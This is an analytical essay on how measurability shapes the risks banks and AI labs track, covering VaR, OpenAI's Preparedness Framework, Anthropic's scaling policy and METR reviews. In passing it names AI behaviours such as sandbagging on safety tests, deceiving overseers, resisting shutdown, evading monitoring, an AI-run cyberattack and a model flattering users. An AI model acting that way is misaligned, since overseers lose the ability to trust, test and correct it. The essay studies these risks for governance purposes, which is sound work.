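| Loss on 15 days | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss on the 10 worst days | $12 million | $500 million |
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average loss on the worst 25 days | $10.8 million | $206 million |

Both portfolios lose more than $10 million on exactly 1% of days, so they have the same VaR. A bank with $100 million to absorb losses could survive any single day with portfolio A, but one of the worst days with portfolio B would ruin it.

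A large bank trades shares, bonds, currencies and more complicated contracts, each with its own measures of risk. Value at risk (VaR) became popular in the 1990s because senior managers badly needed a way to combine these measures into one figure that they could compare across trading desks every day. This internal management tool became part of regulation in 1996, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses.

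VaR also gave traders a way to take risks that it did not measure. A trader could sell insurance against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening and collect the premiums. On its own, the contract would have a 99% VaR of zero however large the possible payout, because the whole loss falls in the worst 1% of outcomes, which the measure excludes. A trader with a VaR limit and an annual bonus would have good reason to sell more of these contracts.

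Models based on the previous few years of prices could also understate risk. Before 2007, such a model would have assigned little risk to top-rated mortgage securities because their prices had barely moved. The rules used a ten-day horizon for every kind of asset, as FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* explains, but in the crisis banks could not sell some assets within ten days at any reasonable price.

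Supervisors had built VaR into the capital requirements, so its blind spot affected how well prepared banks were for the financial crisis as well as what their managers noticed. VaR did not cause the crisis by itself. Banks had borrowed heavily and made bad loans, and many of their losses arose outside the trading business that these requirements covered.

According to CMS's *BIS* (2012), the Basel Committee proposed in May 2012 to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. The Committee's version averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which in the example are the 25 worst days. By this measure, portfolio B is about 19 times as risky as portfolio A. The Committee also proposed a clearer boundary between assets that banks hold for trading and those they hold for the long term, because banks could reduce their capital requirements by choosing where to record an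 asset. It continued the consultation in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) and finalised the standard in January 2016. According to ICMA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, banks were supposed to adopt the standard in 2019, but officials postponed it.

Expected shortfall accounts for extreme losses, but someone still has to estimate them. In a year of about 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is only about six days, and the worst loss a bank could suffer may not be among them. Roos calculates in *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book and fat tails* that the new capital requirements would not, on their own, prevent many insolvencies if extreme losses are common enough.

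VaR is also much easier to check than expected shortfall, the average extreme loss. A supervisor can count the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its 99% VaR, and if there are ten in a year instead of the expected two or three, the model is probably wrong. Testing expected shortfall takes far more data. The Basel standard therefore uses expected shortfall to set capital requirements but still uses VaR to test banks' models.

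## How does a danger get onto a lab's list of tracked risks?

Bank supervisors disagreed about how to measure trading losses, but they all agreed that the rules should cover them. AI labs, by contrast, still have to decide which dangers to test for. If they list only dangers they can measure, then metrics do narrow the set of dangers they track. OpenAI is the best lab to check this on because it has published both its conditions for tracking a danger and its reasons for taking several off its list.

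### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an AI capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
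- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: the same people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

"Measurable" here refers to what a model can do, not to the harm itself. Biological risk meets the criterion because OpenAI can test whether a model helps with the laboratory work, even though nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic. Discrimination by hiring software might not meet the criterion, even if employers could count every applicant wrongly rejected. OpenAI can also call a risk measurable without knowing how likely the harm is.

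Under the Framework, a danger meets this requirement if OpenAI *can* construct a test for it. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the dangers the company tracks as established areas where it has "mature evaluations". That is a stricter standard, and a new danger could take a long time to meet it.

OpenAI acknowledges that it took some of its five criteria from Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Meta's four criteria closely resemble four of OpenAI's. Meta did not make the fifth, measurability, a separate condition, although it did want scenarios that it could simulate. OpenAI's stated policy is therefore to select risks partly by whether they can be measured. But the measurability requirement makes a difference only if some danger meets the other four criteria and can't be measured.

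### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI calls the capabilities that meet its criteria Tracked Categories. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI tests its new frontier models in all three before release, and a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before the public can use it.

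Research Categories are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI named five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources
- sandbagging, or performing differently on safety tests than in real use
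- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers
- helping to create nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI says some of the dangers it doesn't track need more research before it can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could defeat the protections against the tracked dangers. For example, a model that hid its knowledge of biology would make the biology tests useless. If OpenAI finds this behavior, known as sandbagging, it plans either to test in a way that overcomes it or to use a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

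OpenAI lists some dangers that it admits it cannot yet measure well, and it has promised to build the missing tests. This counts against a strict version of selection. But a Research Category has no threshold, so no test result in one automatically obliges OpenAI to hold back a model. Instead, OpenAI has a research programme for these dangers and will share the results "where feasible".

### Persuasion, autonomy and nuclear weapons

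The first version of the Framework, from December 2023, had four Tracked Categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision changed all of them except cybersecurity. OpenAI explained each change but did not go through the five criteria one by one, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Risk | Status since April 2025 | Reason OpenAI gave | Criterion it seems to have failed |
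|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Dropped | Does not fit the definition of severe harm; needs solutions across society | Severe |
| Autonomous replication, long-range autonomy | Research Categories | Threat models not mature enough | Plausible, perhaps also measurable |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Key information is classified; large physical barriers | Measurable, perhaps also plausible |
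| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category of its own | Plausible, net new and potentially irremediable | None |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks even though it had been measuring that risk, which makes persuasion the hardest case for the view that measurability decides what goes on the list. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion based on its own tests. When it dropped the category, it cited its definition of severe harm and did not mention problems with testing. It might still have doubted the tests, since changing someone's mind in a written argument is weak evidence that a model could swing an election.

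The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the first version's Critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could presumably talk its way past the guards at a laboratory or a power station, which would be severe by any definition. OpenAI's argument works better for today's influence campaigns, most of which do far less damage than a pandemic would. The company says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

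OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign that convinced half a country that a fair election was stolen might kill nobody and have no agreed dollar value, so it would not count as severe however much people minded. Espeland and Stevens call this practice of expressing different things in common units commensuration. It can exclude a harm before anyone asks whether a model's abilities are testable. Persuasion failed on severity partly because of the units OpenAI uses.

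Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards, but under the second version, no persuasion score can block a release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as a decision that mass manipulation and disinformation were no longer a critical risk. OpenAI's other policies still ban political manipulation with its products, and the company supports technical standards that show where content came from. It also studies how its models affect users' emotions, which became an urgent subject ten days after the change, when a GPT-4o update began flattering people excessively.

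OpenAI demoted autonomous replication for a different reason. It split its old autonomy category into three, promoted self-improvement, and wrote that the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature". A weak threat model means nobody has convincingly traced how the ability would lead to thousands of deaths, which is mainly a problem of plausibility. Tests did exist, since OpenAI mentions that its evaluations of self-improvement differ from those "applicable to" the other two. But they may not have been good tests, because it is difficult to know what to measure without a clear account of how the harm would happen.

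Nuclear weapons come closest to being a danger that OpenAI left off its main list because it could not measure the risk. Their severity is undisputed. OpenAI says the expertise needed to build one is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk without access to government secrets. But it also argues that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. If that is right, the danger is less plausible as well as harder to test. Secrecy also did not make testing impossible. Anthropic had been working since 2024 with the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff may see the classified material, to assess its models' nuclear knowledge.

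Only one of these three exclusions, then, depended much on measurability, and even that one had another reason behind it.

### Has OpenAI changed the list since?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of the Framework it promised in August. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and for released products. Six weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

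Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the old list. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses two new models, Astra and Sol, in the same three Tracked Categories. Both were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, and Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

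In April 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a Research Category, with no threshold of its own. Its definition came close to describing a model carrying out a cyberattack without a human directing it, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in that helped prompt the rewrite 16 months later.

### Why manipulation is on some lists and off others

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. Similar frameworks at other labs did not include it, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 mentioned highly persuasive models in a footnote, but the company said it did not yet understand them well enough to make commitments. Of the reasons labs have given for leaving persuasion out, this lack of understanding best fits selection.

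The pattern reversed in July 2025, when the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. In September, Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. California's Senate Bill 53, signed the same month, does not name manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI listed it again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the European and Californian rules.

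| List | Main dangers named | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Mentioned, with no commitments |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Dropped |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Included |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Included, with a threshold |
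| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, evading control | Not named |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Included, with no defined levels |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own within five months of each other. The labs had access to much the same science, which suggests that measurability alone doesn't decide what goes on a list. Google DeepMind may have had better tests, because its researchers had worked on manipulation for years. It may also have been responding to the law, since Google had agreed that summer to sign the European code.

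The law clearly influences which risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as a document about specific legal obligations. Only the Frontier Governance Framework includes manipulation. It also has a much lower severity threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

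Yet listing manipulation has so far changed little about how OpenAI assesses it. For cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. For manipulation, it gives no tiers and says only that its approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other risks but is "still in the early stages" with this one. The European code commits signatories to measurable tiers, so OpenAI still has to define them for manipulation. Nuclear risk is treated similarly. The legal document includes it as part of the CBRN category, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

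OpenAI's explanation is that it can deal with manipulation better by watching for misuse after release than by testing models beforehand. This is sensible for influence campaigns, because much of the damage depends on how many fake accounts a campaign runs and who believes them, and a laboratory test of one model reveals little about either. But a framework built on testing before release will always have trouble with harms that appear only in use, even if they are easy to measure once they appear.

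A lab can define tiers for a danger it cannot measure well, as OpenAI has done for loss of control. At its highest tier, a model is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI's tests would also be more likely to miss a model at that tier than at any other. The company calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it could write similar ones for manipulation.

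A legislator or a worried executive can put a danger on a lab's list. Measurement seems to matter more later, when the lab decides whether to give the danger a threshold that can delay a release.

### Harms with many causes

Some harms are hard to list for reasons that have little to do with tests. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others argued that such accounts overlook disasters that build up through many systems and many smaller harms.

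Suppose 50 companies' models each contribute $10 billion of damage to a financial crisis. The total of $500 billion is severe even by OpenAI's standard. But each company could examine its own model, correctly find that the model's share of the damage falls well below that standard, and release the model.

Later definitions are somewhat broader. OpenAI requires that frontier AI enable a causal pathway to the harm, so the model does not have to be the direct cause. The definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that "materially contribute" to a disaster, although the 50 deaths or $1 billion must come from one incident. Thresholds still apply to one model at a time. OpenAI's criteria can also exclude a gradual decline in the reliability of news, spread across hundreds of products, before anyone tries to design a test for it. The decline is arguably not net new, since it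 began before 2021, and it is not instantaneous and might be reversible.

### Who looks for unknown risks?

All five of OpenAI's criteria apply to a danger that somebody has already thought of. Finding the others takes a deliberate search.

The SaferAI study of twelve safety frameworks provides the best evidence on whether companies have committed to one. Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published each score with the supporting passage from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The scores still involve judgement, but a company that disagrees with one can see why it lost marks.

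The median company scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. At least one company had already made each of these stronger commitments, which weakens the excuse that AI risk management is too young for anyone to do better.

Most companies scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks. For this score, Stelling and colleagues looked mainly for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. Most frameworks instead began with set categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

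The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a continuing effort to find "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version instead commits the company to a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts, and to periodic reviews of its risk categories. These steps could uncover a new danger, but they don't make anyone responsible for looking for one.

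The 1975 Reactor Safety Study dismissed questions about failures that its diagrams did not contain. No lab has gone that far, but a lab that tests every model thoroughly in three areas and has nobody searching outside them may neglect other dangers in much the same way. This lack of searching probably limits what labs treat as risk more than OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, because nobody can apply the criteria to a danger that nobody has imagined.

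### The argument for more numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is among the critics who think labs quantify too little, and it wants them to state how likely they think a catastrophe is. A lab's test results may show that a model can find flaws in software or troubleshoot an experiment, but the public can't tell from them how much danger the company believes it is creating. Some executives have given figures in interviews, though such remarks don't commit their companies to anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

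A related complaint is that labs do not say how much risk they would accept. Every company in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues would have accepted conditions without numbers if they were specific enough to verify. They argue that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company states none, but outsiders cannot see that tolerance or notice when it loosens.

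An invented example shows what a stated tolerance would add. A company decides to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill a thousand people. It estimates that without safeguards the chance would be 1 in 100. Its safeguards must then stop 99% of otherwise successful attempts, because

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If testers find that the safeguards stop only 90%, the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the acceptable limit of 1 in 10,000, so the company should not release the model. Without that limit, nobody could judge whether 90% was good enough.

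A fixed tolerance would also make it harder for companies to lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judged risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. Its standard would still depend partly on how the least careful company behaves.

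The estimate of 1 in 100 is the weak point in the calculation. Nobody has the data to support it, and if the true figure were 1 in 10, safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts would leave ten times the risk the company meant to accept. Rasmussen's reactor study had the same problem, even though it had far better records of how reactor parts failed. An AI company could just as easily publish a reassuring figure that nobody can check.

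But test scores and estimates of total risk bear differently on the narrowing claim. A lab can report its cyber and biology results without mentioning other dangers, while an honest estimate of total risk has to include dangers the lab has no test for. If a company put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5% and could trace only one percentage point of that to the risks it tracks, it would have to admit that most of the danger it estimated came from risks it was not testing for.

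## What happens inside a lab once a capability threshold is set?

A danger with a threshold can delay a release, so a lab's staff have a reason to work on it that they do not have for other dangers. This may leave less effort for other safety work.

Labs publish almost no figures on how they divide their safety staff and budgets, so most of the evidence comes from what insiders and outside reviewers have written. Anthropic is the best-documented case.

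### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI models could do little more than chat. The company expected more dangerous abilities to emerge later, so it promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

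In its announcement of version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and lead other companies to adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It expected to need their help because it doubted that one company could protect very capable models from foreign governments.

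In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. They are meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic switched them on because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its models were dangerous.

### The zone of ambiguity

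Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly. A model that failed them would probably be safe, but a model that passes may or may not be able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

An invented example shows how a test can lose its value as models improve. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and any dangerous model would pass the test. At first, only 5% of harmless models pass. If the new model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

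0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%.

A few years later, even harmless models know so much biology that 90% of them pass. The same result now raises the chance only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 11%.

The staff have learned almost nothing from the test, although nobody has changed a single question.

Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions about it. In February 2026 it described the results as ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The delay matters less if a trial finds that last year's model helped novices a great deal, because this year's model would probably help them at least as much. A finding that last year's model barely helped would be weak evidence about this year's.

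Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Its uncertainty is some evidence that staff had not come to equate the danger with the test scores, because the scores would then have settled the question. However, the uncertainty undermined the plan to persuade governments, since Anthropic had a weak case for asking everyone else to act when it could not interpret the results for its own models.

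### What the threshold achieved, according to an insider

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3 of its policy. When Anthropic released that version, he published a long account of how he thought the earlier policy had affected the company. He is not impartial, because he had spent a year pushing for the change and works for the company the old commitments would have restricted. But he was criticising commitments he had once promoted, and he had seen the policy's effects in many departments.

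Karnofsky believes that the ASL-3 threshold gave Anthropic much stronger defences against weapons-related misuse than it would otherwise have had. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

Once the filters had been invented, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers without making those systems too slow or expensive. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners who offered Anthropic's models on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have made the effort and the defences would have been weak.

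In this case the threshold seems to have drawn in people who weren't already working on safety, which would increase the total effort rather than only redistribute it. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much of Anthropic's effort. He asks whether it is better for a model to resist jailbreaks very well on a few topics or moderately well on many. The second approach might have prevented more harm, even though Anthropic succeeded against weapons-related jailbreaks.

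The classifiers that the threshold had led Anthropic to install also had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide for security specialists to the company's report. The ASL-3 safeguards had been in place for only about 15 months.

### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 had a more mixed effect on information security. Karnofsky says Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that seemed especially promising, above all limits on how fast data could leave its networks. Model weights are very large files, so a strict limit makes them slow to steal. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 1 gigabyte a second could copy them in about 33 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second it would take 23 days, and the company would have a good chance of noticing.

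The same limit does little to protect small files. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy a list of passwords almost instantly. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that they led Anthropic to put too little into ordinary security, which consists of many small, unexciting improvements that help against a wide range of attacks.

His account is the most direct evidence of displacement in Anthropic's case, but he gives no staffing or spending figures and says only that the neglect may have happened. He also credits the policy with making Anthropic expand its security work faster. If that work grew enough, ordinary security might have gained resources even if its share of the total fell.

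It is also unclear whether measurement was responsible. Anthropic focused on protecting weights because its policy named weight theft as a priority, and the policy could have had this effect without any test scores. A written priority can evidently displace other work even when people disagree about what it means. Some staff believed the standard should stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available, while others thought it required less.

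### Pressure to stay below the next line

Staff generally understood that ASL-4 would require Anthropic to protect its weights from government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

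The urgency that had produced the ASL-3 defences disappeared. Staff could try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the threshold was further off than it seemed. Karnofsky concluded from this that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He also says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities in question or that the company's safeguards were on track to be good enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. But an organisation can be biased without anyone deciding to mislead, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and one possible answer would halt its business. Anthropic had resolved its doubts in favour of caution at ASL-3, at what it later called a reasonable cost, but doing the same at the next level would have been far more expensive.

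Outsiders would find such a bias hard to detect. Inspectors caught English ambulance services by plotting thousands of response times, but a lab makes only a few threshold judgements a year, each about a different model, which is too little data to show a pattern.

### Did Anthropic drop its commitments when they began to bind?

Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, and the July revision did not restore it. Critics say that Anthropic dropped its commitments just as keeping them was about to require sacrifices. Karnofsky's own account partly supports them, because he describes a company that expected to reach the thresholds soon and could not meet the requirements. A promise that a company withdraws before it has to keep it does not restrain the company when restraint matters most. Competitors may conclude they can do the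 same.

Karnofsky answers that he never saw a pause by one company as a main purpose of these policies. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed a cautious developer to continue if others were racing ahead, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. He thinks a company that paused without convincing evidence of danger would look alarmist and help its less careful rivals. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer commitment. One critic had expected the commitments to weaken, and was more disappointed by what seemed an attempt to avoid responsibility for the lack of government regulation.

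Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the dates do not support the idea of a last-minute escape. But acting early does not answer the critics' main point, since he still wanted to change the policy before the higher requirements applied. Anthropic could have kept its old commitments and openly invoked an exception when it needed one. Karnofsky considers that option defensible, but he expected that having two incompatible plans would confuse staff and that the public would not react to the announcement. Critics can fairly reply that, because Anthropic changed the policy instead, the public had no chance to react to such an announcement.

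### Graded goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The list also includes broad security and policy work that no capability test would have triggered.

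These goals may do more for neglected work than a distant requirement that nobody can meet. However, the people who set the goals also have to meet them, so they have a reason to aim low. Soviet factory directors had a similar reason to hide how much they could produce. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it, but no outside body decides whether the goal was ambitious.

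Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards fit together. Karnofsky had already seen a benefit from a precursor to these reports, which described the company's ASL-3 safeguards. When colleagues proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

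The second report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He adds that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst of it.

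Outside reviewers can check for that. Anthropic requires such a review only when its models meet certain conditions. They had not met them when it introduced the policy, but it began trial reviews straight away. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report about AI speeding up AI research, and found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, but METR thought that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people's answers to such questions were unreliable. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

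### Is AI doubling the speed of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic sets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress at twice the normal pace, whether observed or expected. In the August report, the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster. But it did not believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

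Both statements could be true. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, with 5 days for coding and 50 for everything else, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need 50 days. Real researchers can adapt by choosing projects that need more code, which makes the true effect harder to calculate. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that the gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than a factor of two, although some of his colleagues disagree.

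METR then spent 11 weeks looking for better evidence. Its staff examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

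The estimate is uncertain enough to support either verdict on whether the threshold was crossed. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic's. It compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, while Anthropic compared its research with that of a hypothetical company without AI help.

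Readers cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The organisation says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

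On the same day, METR responded to the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had now publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in six months, which suggests that the company did not want outside review only for show.

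On 10 November, Anthropic said in an IPO filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once it no longer had to pause after an unwelcome answer. The November statement fits that prediction, but it also fits two less flattering explanations. METR had just published its doubts, so silence would have been awkward, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk. The wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that it had misjudged its July models.

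Anthropic announced that it had crossed a serious threshold without a test result to prove it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs recognise only measured risks. It may have to rely on forecasts more often, because its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

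### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI similarly could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It settled the question in 25 days, whereas Anthropic's doubts about biology had lasted more than nine months when it published version 3. The main difference is that a company can safely let a model attack real software in an isolated environment, but cannot let novices try to make a real weapon.

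Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench made staff at OpenAI suspicious, because it might have seen the answers in training. They built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well on this too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Bevan and Hood thought managers should use an imperfect indicator in this way, as a reason to look further.

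Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown that followed as required by OpenAI's framework. But the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier also affected many of the same decisions. OpenAI's descriptions let us separate some of the steps, though the second column is partly interpretation.

| Step OpenAI took | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Break-in |
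| Paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the break-in |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Threshold |
| Extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Threshold |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The threshold therefore probably played a smaller part in the two-week pause than the early reports implied.

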